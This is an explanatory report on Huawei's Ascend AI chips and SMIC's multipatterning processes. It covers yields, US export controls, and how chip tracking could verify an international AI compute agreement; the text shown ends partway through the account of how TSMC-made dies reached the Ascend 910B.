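# Chinese AI chip production by Huawei and SMIC, and the limits of supply-chain tracking

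## What is in an AI chip, and why would an AI agreement track it?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend, leads in China. Both companies have their chips made by a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia uses TSMC, in Taiwan. Huawei also used TSMC until the US government cut off its access in 2020, and has since turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the most advanced foundry in China.

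That change of supplier also matters for an international agreement on AI. Some proposals for such an agreement would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and would verify compliance by tracking the chips. Tracking is easiest while a few known companies make all the chips, and becomes harder when a party to the agreement has its own chip designer and foundry.

### From design to data centre

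"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device containing several dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and computing, divides the core of a package into logic and memory. The logic die does the computing. The memory stores the data and has to deliver it fast enough to keep the logic die in use.

Making a chip starts with its design. Engineers lay out the circuits in specialised software, and the mature programs for advanced chips come from American companies. Nvidia designs its own chips, and a subsidiary called HiSilicon designs Huawei's. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7-nanometre-class processors, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Both companies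 designed their processors in house, and TSMC made them. US software firms have been unable to renew Huawei's licences since 2020, and industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely used pirated software to design its 2023 phone processor.

The foundry turns the design into silicon. Its factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and builds up the circuits in layers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch material away or deposit more of it. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual rectangles of silicon that each carry a copy of the same circuits. AI chips use large dies. The practical limit is about 850 mm², and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size. Larger dies are more likely to contain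 a defect, so the yield, or share of dies that work, falls steeply as die size increases. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 mm² for the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, which depends more heavily on SMIC.

Foundries group their manufacturing technology into process nodes, which are conventionally named in nanometres, though the name need not match the size of any feature on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC's newest nodes rely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines. SMIC has none, and instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with multipatterning, which builds one dense layer in several passes. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process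 used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

An AI chip's memory comes from different factories than its logic die. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic die. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production. Nvidia buys from this group. Huawei has also used Korean memory, much of it from a stockpile. Its main domestic source is CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which began 2026 with too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

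Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks, which sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring gives them thousands of short connections. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC packages chips for Nvidia with a technique called CoWoS. Huawei sent a team of HiSilicon engineers to SJ Semiconductor, a little-known firm in Jiangyin, to develop a substitute. Sources told Nikkei Asia that by late 2024 the firm could offer a viable alternative, with a peak capacity of about a tenth of TSMC's.

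The packages then go into servers, and the servers into racks. According to the *Business* chapter of its annual report, Nvidia sells rack-scale systems, smaller subsystems and single modules, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. One of its racks links 72 AI chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks.

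### The US controls

Two US export rules shaped this division of labour. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may send US goods only with a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. It applies widely in this industry because every 7-nanometre fab in the world depends on controlled US technology, as CSIS pointed out in 2023.

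- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, at first over alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran and obstruction of the investigation. The listing left large gaps. US firms went on selling Huawei chips that they made outside the United States, and HiSilicon went on ordering its own designs from foreign foundries.
- May and August 2020: the department closed those gaps. Its May announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, required a licence for chips that a foreign foundry makes to Huawei's designs on US equipment, with 120 days' grace for work already under way. This is the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. In August the department extended it to other companies' chips bound for Huawei.
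- December 2020: SMIC went on the Entity List. The U.S. Department of Commerce would refuse by default any licence for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Few items fit that description, because fabs use nearly all the same machines for older chips as well, and CSIS concludes that EUV lithography was almost the only thing the listing definitely blocked.
- October 2022: the controls widened from named companies to the whole of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) covered advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, and supplies to any Chinese fab making logic chips with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. It also restricted Americans from helping such fabs without a licence.
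- December 2024: the same bureau, part of the Commerce Department, turned to memory. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) placed controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

The 2020 rules hurt Huawei's phone business, which sold 240 million phones in 2019 but at the start of 2023 hoped to sell only 30 million that year. The rules also gave HiSilicon and SMIC a strong reason to work together. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. For a year after the chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia could still legally sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with reduced interconnect speed. An update in October 2023 stopped these sales.

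In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened export policy by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. In November the government tightened policy again, for data centres outside China.

### Why an agreement would count chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from one country, whereas an agreement to limit AI development would aim to let each party check that the others are keeping their word. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards building powerful AI under present conditions as likely to kill everyone, gives the usual reasoning for tracking chips in its *Summary* of its own 2024 paper on verification. The most capable models tend to be those with the largest training runs, so the amount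 of computing used in training is a useful but imperfect measure of capability. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and Nvidia describes systems that link hundreds of thousands.

Chips are also easier to inspect than software, including trained models, which anyone can copy onto a disk and carry out of the building. A rack of AI chips stays in place, so inspectors can visit it, count the packages, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to the inspections under the START nuclear arms treaties. MIRI would rather track chips than data centres, partly because many data centres never train an AI, and partly because a few companies handle nearly all the work at each step of the chip supply chain. Those companies' records would therefore cover nearly all of the supply chain.

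It is less clear how many chips would have to go missing to matter. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a figure discussed in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A thousand such chips running continuously would take about four months to do that. The figure understates what the laboratory needed because it leaves out the experiments before the final run. Even so, by this figure a strong 2024 model needed far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier run takes. MIRI counts better algorithms, and methods that spread training over many small sites, among the main difficulties for verification. An agreement that caps only the very largest runs could tolerate a leak of several thousand chips, but one with a low cap could not.

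### Tracking, and two ways it can miss chips

Supply-chain tracking means following chips, parts or tools from the maker to the place of use through records, registries and checks. For an Nvidia chip, tracking would start at a TSMC fab in Taiwan, which would record how many good logic dies came off each wafer. The packaging line, which joins two of those dies to their memory, would give the package a serial number and enter it in a registry. A server maker would build the package into a rack of 72 and report the sale, and the buyer would register the rack at a named data centre. Some months later, an inspector would read the serial numbers in the rack and compare them with the registry. If any chips were missing, the registry would show who last had them.

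Parts of such a system already exist as export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra checks for foundries and packaging companies, at the start of the supply chain. US officials also carry out end-use checks on foreign buyers, but these require the host government's consent. Since October 2022, if a government delays a check for 60 days, the buyer can be placed on a list of unverified companies and later on the Entity List. A chip could also reveal its rough location through the delay in signals it exchanges with several distant servers, though MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key from current hardware and fake the response.

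A chip can escape this kind of account through diversion or domestic production. Diversion means that a tracked maker's chips reach a user they were not intended for. Examples include smuggled Nvidia servers and the dies that TSMC made for an intermediary and that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The newest US rule, described in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), treats Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as places with a higher risk of diversion to China. It requires a licence to ship the chips it covers to these countries, except to data centres that US companies run there. It also requires overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Chips used this way stay at their registered address while the customer works from another country, so a registry of locations would not reveal the remote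 use.

Chips that a state's own companies design and make never enter the tracked supply chain. In its DeepSeek report, CSIS gives US policy two separate tasks, preventing large-scale smuggling and preventing Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It expects export controls to slow both at best.

The difference between diverting chips and making them outside the tracking system matters more for an agreement than for export controls. A diverted chip's manufacture and sale were recorded, so a good enough audit will find a serial number with no chip behind it. An audit of the same records can't reveal a chip from a fab outside the system, because the chip was never in them. A registry that balances perfectly is therefore decent evidence against diversion but no evidence about production outside the system.

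A chip can combine a Chinese design with foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, in which analysts took the device apart to find out who made its components, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. These parts are the hardest to make, and they came from companies that a tracking system would cover. A registry of finished Nvidia packages would have missed the chip. A registry that tracked dies and memory stacks from the factories that made them might have caught it, but this becomes less likely as Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones.

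## How does SMIC make advanced chips without EUV machines?

Huawei can replace the logic dies it once got from TSMC only if SMIC can make them with DUV machines and multipatterning. This method works well enough for Huawei's phone processors, but AI chip dies are several times larger and much harder to make.

### The limit of a single exposure

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and a lens projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. A light-sensitive coating called resist records the image. Light spreads as it passes through fine openings, and when the lines on the mask are too close together, the lens can't collect enough of the spread light to show them separately. Engineers write the limit as

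half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Pitch is the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of the next line, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The wavelength of the light is λ. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the illumination angle and resist quality, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

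The most capable DUV machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is a pitch of about 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with a typical numerical aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a pitch of about 20 nm. Factories print pitches somewhat larger than these minimums.

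The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the smallest pitch that one DUV exposure can print. But the formula limits the spacing of lines, not their width. All multipatterning methods rely on the fact that a factory can make a line much thinner than 36 nm if the neighbouring lines are far enough away, and can add closer lines afterwards.

### Multipatterning, step by step

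The most direct method, called LELE (litho-etch, litho-etch), is to repeat the whole cycle of lithography and etching. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines at a pitch of 40 nm. The factory splits the design between two masks, each with every second line, so that each set has a pitch of 80 nm, which one exposure can print. It prints the first set and etches it into a hard film on the wafer. It then applies fresh resist, prints the second set in the gaps and etches again. A final etch transfers the combined pattern into the material underneath.

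LELE leaves designers fairly free, since each mask can hold shapes of different widths and spacings. But every split adds a mask, an exposure and an etch, and the exposures have to line up. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm too far to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 17 and 23 nm. Wires that are too close can interfere with each other or touch. A third pass adds another set of lines that must align with the first two.

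Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids most of this problem. For the same 40 nm pitch, the factory prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, 80 nm apart. It deposits a thin, even film over everything and then etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each ridge. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, for each one. The wafer now has twice as many lines as the machine printed. The ridge width and film thickness set the spacing, so the factory doesn't have to align a second exposure between the lines.

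However, SADP restricts the layout because it produces long parallel lines of nearly equal width. The film also runs around the ends of each ridge, so each pair of walls forms a closed loop. The factory needs at least one more mask to cut the loops and remove unwanted stretches of line, and these cuts must still line up with the pattern. If the ridges are too wide or too narrow, the gaps between lines alternate between wide and narrow, as they do in a misaligned LELE layer.

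Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer step twice. The walls from the first round serve as ridges for the second, so each printed ridge becomes four lines. SMIC appears to use SAQP to make its transistor fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer that SMIC prints ridges 128 nm apart and turns them into fins at a pitch of about 32 nm.

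In principle, SAQP lets a DUV machine make lines at a pitch as small as 19 nm, according to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred's analysis of an SMIC patent application. That figure implies a practical limit of about 76 nm for one exposure and 38 nm for SADP. But SAQP requires more masks and steps. For a dense layer of wires, chentfred counts one mask for the ridges and up to four more to cut or block parts of the lines, whereas a single EUV exposure could print lines at a pitch of 32 nm directly. SAQP also involves two rounds of film deposition and etching, and small errors in the ridges and both films add up. In SMIC's tightest wires, Ahmad and Wagner saw widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm.

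The patent application, which SMIC filed in China in October 2024, shows how much effort the company is putting into regaining some freedom of layout. The design uses SAQP to pattern a chip's dense zones, with a target pitch of 24 nm, and LELE to pattern looser zones at 38 nm or more, where designers can vary the size and spacing of features. Simply combining the two methods would take two additional masks, but SMIC keeps the total at five by using some masks for two purposes. For example, the same mask prints trenches in the looser zone and opens areas for blocking in the dense one. At a pitch of 24 nm, the rows of transistors could be about as short as those in TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, though chentfred expects the looser zones to take away much of the density. A patent application does not show that SMIC can make such a chip in quantity.

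### From N+1 to N+3

SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that products containing chips made with SMIC's first 7-nanometre-class process, N+1, were already shipping. The second, N+2, drew far more attention because Huawei used it for the Kirin 9000S, the processor in its 2023 Mate60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process. The 9000S's features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of 5 nm chips, and the pitches of its gates, fins and lower wires matched a 7 nm process.

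N+2 remained SMIC's best process in volume production for about two years. When Huawei launched a laptop in May 2025, rumours spread that its Kirin X90 processor was a 5 nm chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was also made with N+2, and inferred that SMIC could not yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale. TechInsights still used "5nm" as another name for N+3, a process nobody had yet found in a product.

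SMIC's N+3 process appeared at the end of 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Chen (2025), in *Kirin 9030*, cited a press report that described the chip as "5 nm-grade" and put its density at about 125 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of an early Samsung 5 nm process. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported measurements of the chip itself. These confirmed that the process was N+3, but TechInsights described it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

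Ahmad and Wagner published more detailed measurements in June 2026. They cut thin slices through a Kirin 9030 and a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7 nm process, and imaged them with an electron microscope. They used only a handful of slices, so individual values could be slightly off. Most of the N+2 values below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Measurement (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
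|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a row of transistors | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of lowest wires (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of second layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of third layer (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Pitch of fourth layer (M3) | 44 | 44 | 40 |

These pitches closely match the limits of multipatterning. The 32.5 nm wires are too close together for SADP, so SMIC has to use SAQP. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are at the limit of what SADP can do. Several layers higher up, the wires have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, just wide enough for a single exposure. By contrast, none of the N6 layers that Ahmad and Wagner measured needs quadruple patterning.

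Ahmad and Wagner use the gate pitch and row height to calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers. The method weights the areas of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element (40%), so it measures the process more than any one chip. By the same measure, they put TSMC's 5 nm process at roughly 138 million. N+3, which the press called a 5 nm process, is therefore about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process and slightly denser than N6, so "6-nanometre class" would be a fair label.

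SMIC achieved this density through finer lithography and by adapting the transistors' design and layout to the process, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. N+3 uses two fins per transistor, where the first finned processes used three or four. It saves space by placing the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. It also leaves a narrower isolating break between neighbouring circuits. Fewer fins mean less current, and the narrower breaks make each transistor's behaviour depend more on what is next to it. TSMC offers both a compact two-fin library of circuits and a faster three-fin one, but Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin kind in the Kirin 9030.

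The two teardown firms disagree somewhat about how SMIC improved on N+2. TechInsights saw little change in the fin pitch, the gate pitch or the basic shape of the transistors, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Ahmad and Wagner report a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than on N+2 and rows 9.5% shorter, which together reduce the area of a standard circuit by 18%. They also measured a similar reduction in the area of memory cells, which supports their account.

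A single pitch can also mislead. SMIC's wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in the latest Intel chips, but Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* explains why this means little. Intel's process is denser overall and delivers power from the back of the chip, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together. Density is also a poor guide to performance. The Kirin 9030 Pro is about as fast as leading Android phones of three years earlier, and its fastest core does less integer work at 4.5 W than one of Apple's low-power cores does at 1 W. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs and some from SMIC's process. Poor efficiency is a greater handicap in a data centre than in a phone, because power and cooling are a large part of a data centre's cost.

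### Why die size matters so much

Every additional pass is another chance for a particle, a misaligned cut or an uneven film to spoil a circuit. The simplest model of yield treats such defects as falling at random over the wafer, with any one of them enough to kill a die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Because the area is in the exponent, doubling it squares the yield. A design with a 50% yield would have a 25% yield at twice the area.

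Epoch AI applies this model to the Kirin 9020, an N+2 phone processor with an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of those dies work, a figure that nobody outside the two companies is known to have measured. A 70% yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and the rest follows from the formula. The table also includes estimates of how many dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, allowing for waste at the round edge.

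| Die area | Example | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% (assumed) | 460 | 320 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 logic die | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C logic die | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² | near the largest size possible | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950 each hold two logic dies. At this defect density, a wafer of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would supply 7 packages and a wafer of the 950's 400 mm² dies would supply 25, before any losses in packaging. The 950 has 40% less logic area per package, but each wafer would supply about three and a half times as many packages and about 20,000 mm² of working silicon, compared with roughly 9,000 for the 910C. Switching to smaller dies made less sense while TSMC supplied Huawei's dies, since a mature process with fewer defects loses much less from large ones.

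The model probably underestimates the yield of AI chips. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than if they were scattered randomly. AI processors also consist of many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. The Ascend 910B's logic die appears to have 25 cores, according to Tom's Hardware, which would allow some to be disabled. However, the 70% assumption is for N+2. N+3 is newer and uses more quadruple patterning, so it may well have more defects.

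Published estimates of SMIC's actual yields are few, and most are second-hand:

- Before SMIC began volume production of what the press called its 5 nm process, a press report that a user posted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, forecast a yield of about 30% and a price 50% above TSMC's.
- In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to reach 30% by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which took the figure from part of a bank report that someone had shared on social media.
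- In an article on the 2026 production plans of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, Tom's Hardware put the yield of its dies at SMIC near 20%.
- In February 2026, Dolphin Research's *SMIC* (2026), a note for investors, attributed the company's weaker profit margin in the last quarter of 2025 mainly to low yield on its 7 nm-class process.

These figures are compatible with the worked example. If the Morgan Stanley estimate referred to dies of about 665 mm², it would imply 0.18 defects per square centimetre, a phone-chip yield of about 78% and a yield of nearly 50% at 400 mm². Cambricon's 20% is close to the example's 18% for a large die, but the comparison depends on the size of Cambricon's dies. A yield of 35% to 50% is a reasonable guess for the Ascend 950's logic die if N+3 has the same defect density as N+2, but it is too high if N+3 has more defects.

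### Does the Ascend 950 use N+3?

Specialists have disagreed about whether N+3 can make such dies. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (17 March 2026), TechInsights accepted that SMIC could make a production-quality phone chip with N+3, but judged that the process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on such large dies. TechInsights added that China might keep developing the process for national pride, without commercial success.

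Three days later Huawei presented the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950, and an accelerator card that carries it, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Epoch AI describes the logic dies of both the 950 and its planned 2027 successor, the Ascend 960, as N+3 products, and puts the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. If Epoch AI is right on both points, SMIC was already making AI dies with N+3 in quantity when TechInsights published its judgement.

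One good cross-section of an Ascend 950 logic die would identify its process, because the lowest wires have a pitch of 40 nm on N+2 and 32.5 nm on N+3. Nobody appears to have published one. Epoch AI refers to a purported photograph of the 950PR that shows two logic dies between other components, but a photograph at that scale can't reveal the process. Three months after the launch, Ahmad and Wagner still considered the use of SMIC's newest techniques in Ascend chips a question for future teardowns.

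Past guesses about SMIC's role have been wrong, which is a reason for caution. Tom's Hardware once reported that SMIC was believed to have made the Ascend 910B's logic die with N+1, but a teardown later found dies from TSMC. The Kirin X90 rumours of 2025 were also wrong. N+2 would have been the safer choice for the 950, because TrendForce still described it as the advanced Chinese process with the best stability and yield. That description appeared in a report on Cambricon's results for the first three quarters of 2025.

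TechInsights' and Epoch AI's accounts conflict less than they seem to. TechInsights was objecting to low yields on large dies, and Huawei has made its dies 40% smaller. By May, TechInsights was itself discussing, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer production and Huawei uses smaller dies and advanced packaging to make up for the older process. Whether the process is "viable" also depends on who pays. A foundry with competitors would struggle to sell a process that wastes two dies out of three. But Huawei cannot order from TSMC, and the Chinese government wants a domestic supply, so a yield of 35% may be acceptable to both. A working chip would matter to an agreement that limits computing power even if the chip were expensive. Epoch AI's account is more likely on present evidence, but a teardown is needed to confirm it.

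### What SMIC can still do with DUV

N+3 is close to the practical limits of DUV in several layers, but Ahmad and Wagner think at least one more DUV process is possible. They sketch a possible N+4 with a gate pitch of 54 nm and rows of transistors 198 nm high. That would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which Huawei was already using in 2020.

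To get there, SMIC would have to reduce the number of lowest-level wires in each row from five to four and narrow the isolation between the two types of transistor. The pitch of the third layer of wires would shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, below the 38 nm minimum for SADP, so that layer would also need quadruple patterning. The second layer would probably need it too, unless SMIC adopted a looser grid and gave up some freedom in routing the wires. Each change is plausible by itself, but Ahmad and Wagner expect that together they would make N+4 harder, slower and more expensive to develop than N+3 was.

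After that, a possible N+5 would move the power supply and some of the contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front and allow slightly wider spacing between some of the tightest wires, giving a density of about 164 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to thin each wafer, align new features on the back with the transistors on the front, and build wiring on the back. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028 and thinks SMIC will stay at processes equivalent to 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade. It also notes that more complex multipatterning lowers throughput, because each wafer needs more passes through the same machines.

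Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, a foundry in the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction rather than by choice. If so, tracking only SMIC's factories would miss part of China's advanced chip production.

### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack dies, an approach it calls LogicFolding. In a flat chip, signals between distant circuits travel along long wires, which need amplifiers to keep the delay down. These wires account for a large share of a modern processor's delay and energy use. LogicFolding splits the circuits between two dies bonded face to face, so that some signals travel only a short vertical distance. This requires very dense connections, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly, without solder.

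Huawei launched the first product, a phone processor called the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). Huawei claims that the chip is 55% denser than the previous one and that, at equal performance, power use fell by 66% in the AI processor, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the fastest general-purpose cores (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

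Teardown images of the Kirin 9050 Pro show two equal-sized dies of about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi reports that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and is made with the N+3 process, while the lower die is made with the older N+2 process and holds caches (small, fast memories) and input and output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up roughly 8% of its usable area.

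That is a more modest design than the one Huawei had described. Before the launch, Ahmad and Wagner explained LogicFolding as dividing the logic of a single block between dies, and contrasted it with AMD's V-Cache, which puts extra memory above or below a processor. In the finished chip, most of the computing circuits are still on one die. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output. Still, the bonds are much denser than AMD's, and each major block does span both dies, with its caches on the lower one. The chip proves that Huawei's suppliers can bond two active dies for a phone on sale, but it is weaker evidence that they can divide a block's logic between dies.

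Huawei's density figures also need care because Huawei counts all the transistors in a stack against the footprint of one die. By that method, density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million. Huawei's roadmap reaches 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it presents as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner put the same roadmap at 215 and 295 million. The two versions differ by about the same ratio as the two figures for the flat N+3 chip, 155 and 113 million, so they seem to be one plan counted in two ways. When Ahmad and Wagner apply the footprint method to AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that stacks dies from TSMC, they get 460 million, well above Huawei's 2031 target.

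Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until the Ascend 990 in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first stacked AI chips. Stacking is easier to introduce in phones because heat is harder to remove from a stack, and a phone processor draws perhaps 10 W while an Ascend chip draws hundreds. Yield is another obstacle. If a factory bonds whole wafers without knowing which dies work, a stack works only if both of its dies happen to be good. With Epoch AI's assumed defect density, about half of the stacks of 137 mm² dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of the stacks of 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of this loss, but the factory would then have to place dies one by one with great precision, and a failed bond would waste two good dies. An analyst quoted by 凤凰网 suspects that even the Kirin 9050 Pro still has a low yield of finished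 packages, since Huawei puts the chip only in the top models of its Mate 90 phones.

Stacking also doesn't increase the number of transistors SMIC can make on a wafer. The Kirin 9050 Pro uses about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. A folded Ascend chip could be faster and more efficient than a flat one with the same footprint, but each would use more wafer area.

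## How did dies made by TSMC get into Huawei's Ascend 910B?

Huawei was selling large AI chips before SMIC could make large dies in quantity. It could do so because TSMC had made many of the logic dies. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies as its own product, and they ended up with Huawei, which US rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 910B

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, openly and legally. According to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware), the package held one compute die, one input/output die, four stacks of HBM and two blank dies that evened out the layout. The compute die had 32 AI cores and measured 456 mm². TSMC made it with N7+, a version of its 7 nm process that uses EUV for a few layers.

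Huawei expected a large market at home. As CSIS recounts, the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years, and Huawei had a 7 nm AI chip scheduled for production at TSMC in 2020. The US rule of May 2020 disrupted that plan. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, TSMC has shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020, when the rule's 120-day grace period ended. Huawei could not meet demand in China, and Nvidia benefited.

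Many outsiders assumed that SMIC had made the next chip, the Ascend 910B. SMIC had shown in 2023 that it could make a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei, and foreign foundries were not supposed to take Huawei's orders. Die photographs published by an analyst using the name Kurnalsalts seemed to support this assumption. The 910B's compute die had only 25 cores but measured 665 mm², or about 27 mm² per core, compared with 14 mm² in the original 910. Tom's Hardware thought that either SMIC's process was much less dense than TSMC's or HiSilicon had greatly enlarged the cores, and considered the latter unlikely.

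If TSMC made the die, the transistor density of SMIC's process can't explain the die's size, and HiSilicon probably enlarged the cores. A photograph at that scale shows a die's dimensions and main blocks, which depend on the designer as much as on the foundry.

### How a teardown identified TSMC

On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators and found a 910B die from TSMC. The article relied on people familiar with the teardown because TechInsights had not published its report.

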